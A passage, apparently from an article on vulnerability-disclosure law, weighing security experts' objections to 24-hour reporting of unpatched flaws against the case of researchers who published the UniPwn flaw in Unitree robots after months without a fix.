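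In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security specialists raised a different objection. They argued that reporting unrepaired flaws to government bodies within 24 hours would create a collection of secrets that intruders would want to steal and intelligence agencies might want to use. The final text lets authorities delay passing on a report for good security reasons, but the objection still has some force because the first authority to receive the report has to protect it. A legal duty to repair flaws without delay would, however, have given Makris and Finisterre a regulator to turn to during the months they waited for Unitree to act on UniPwn. They then published while the robots were still vulnerable.
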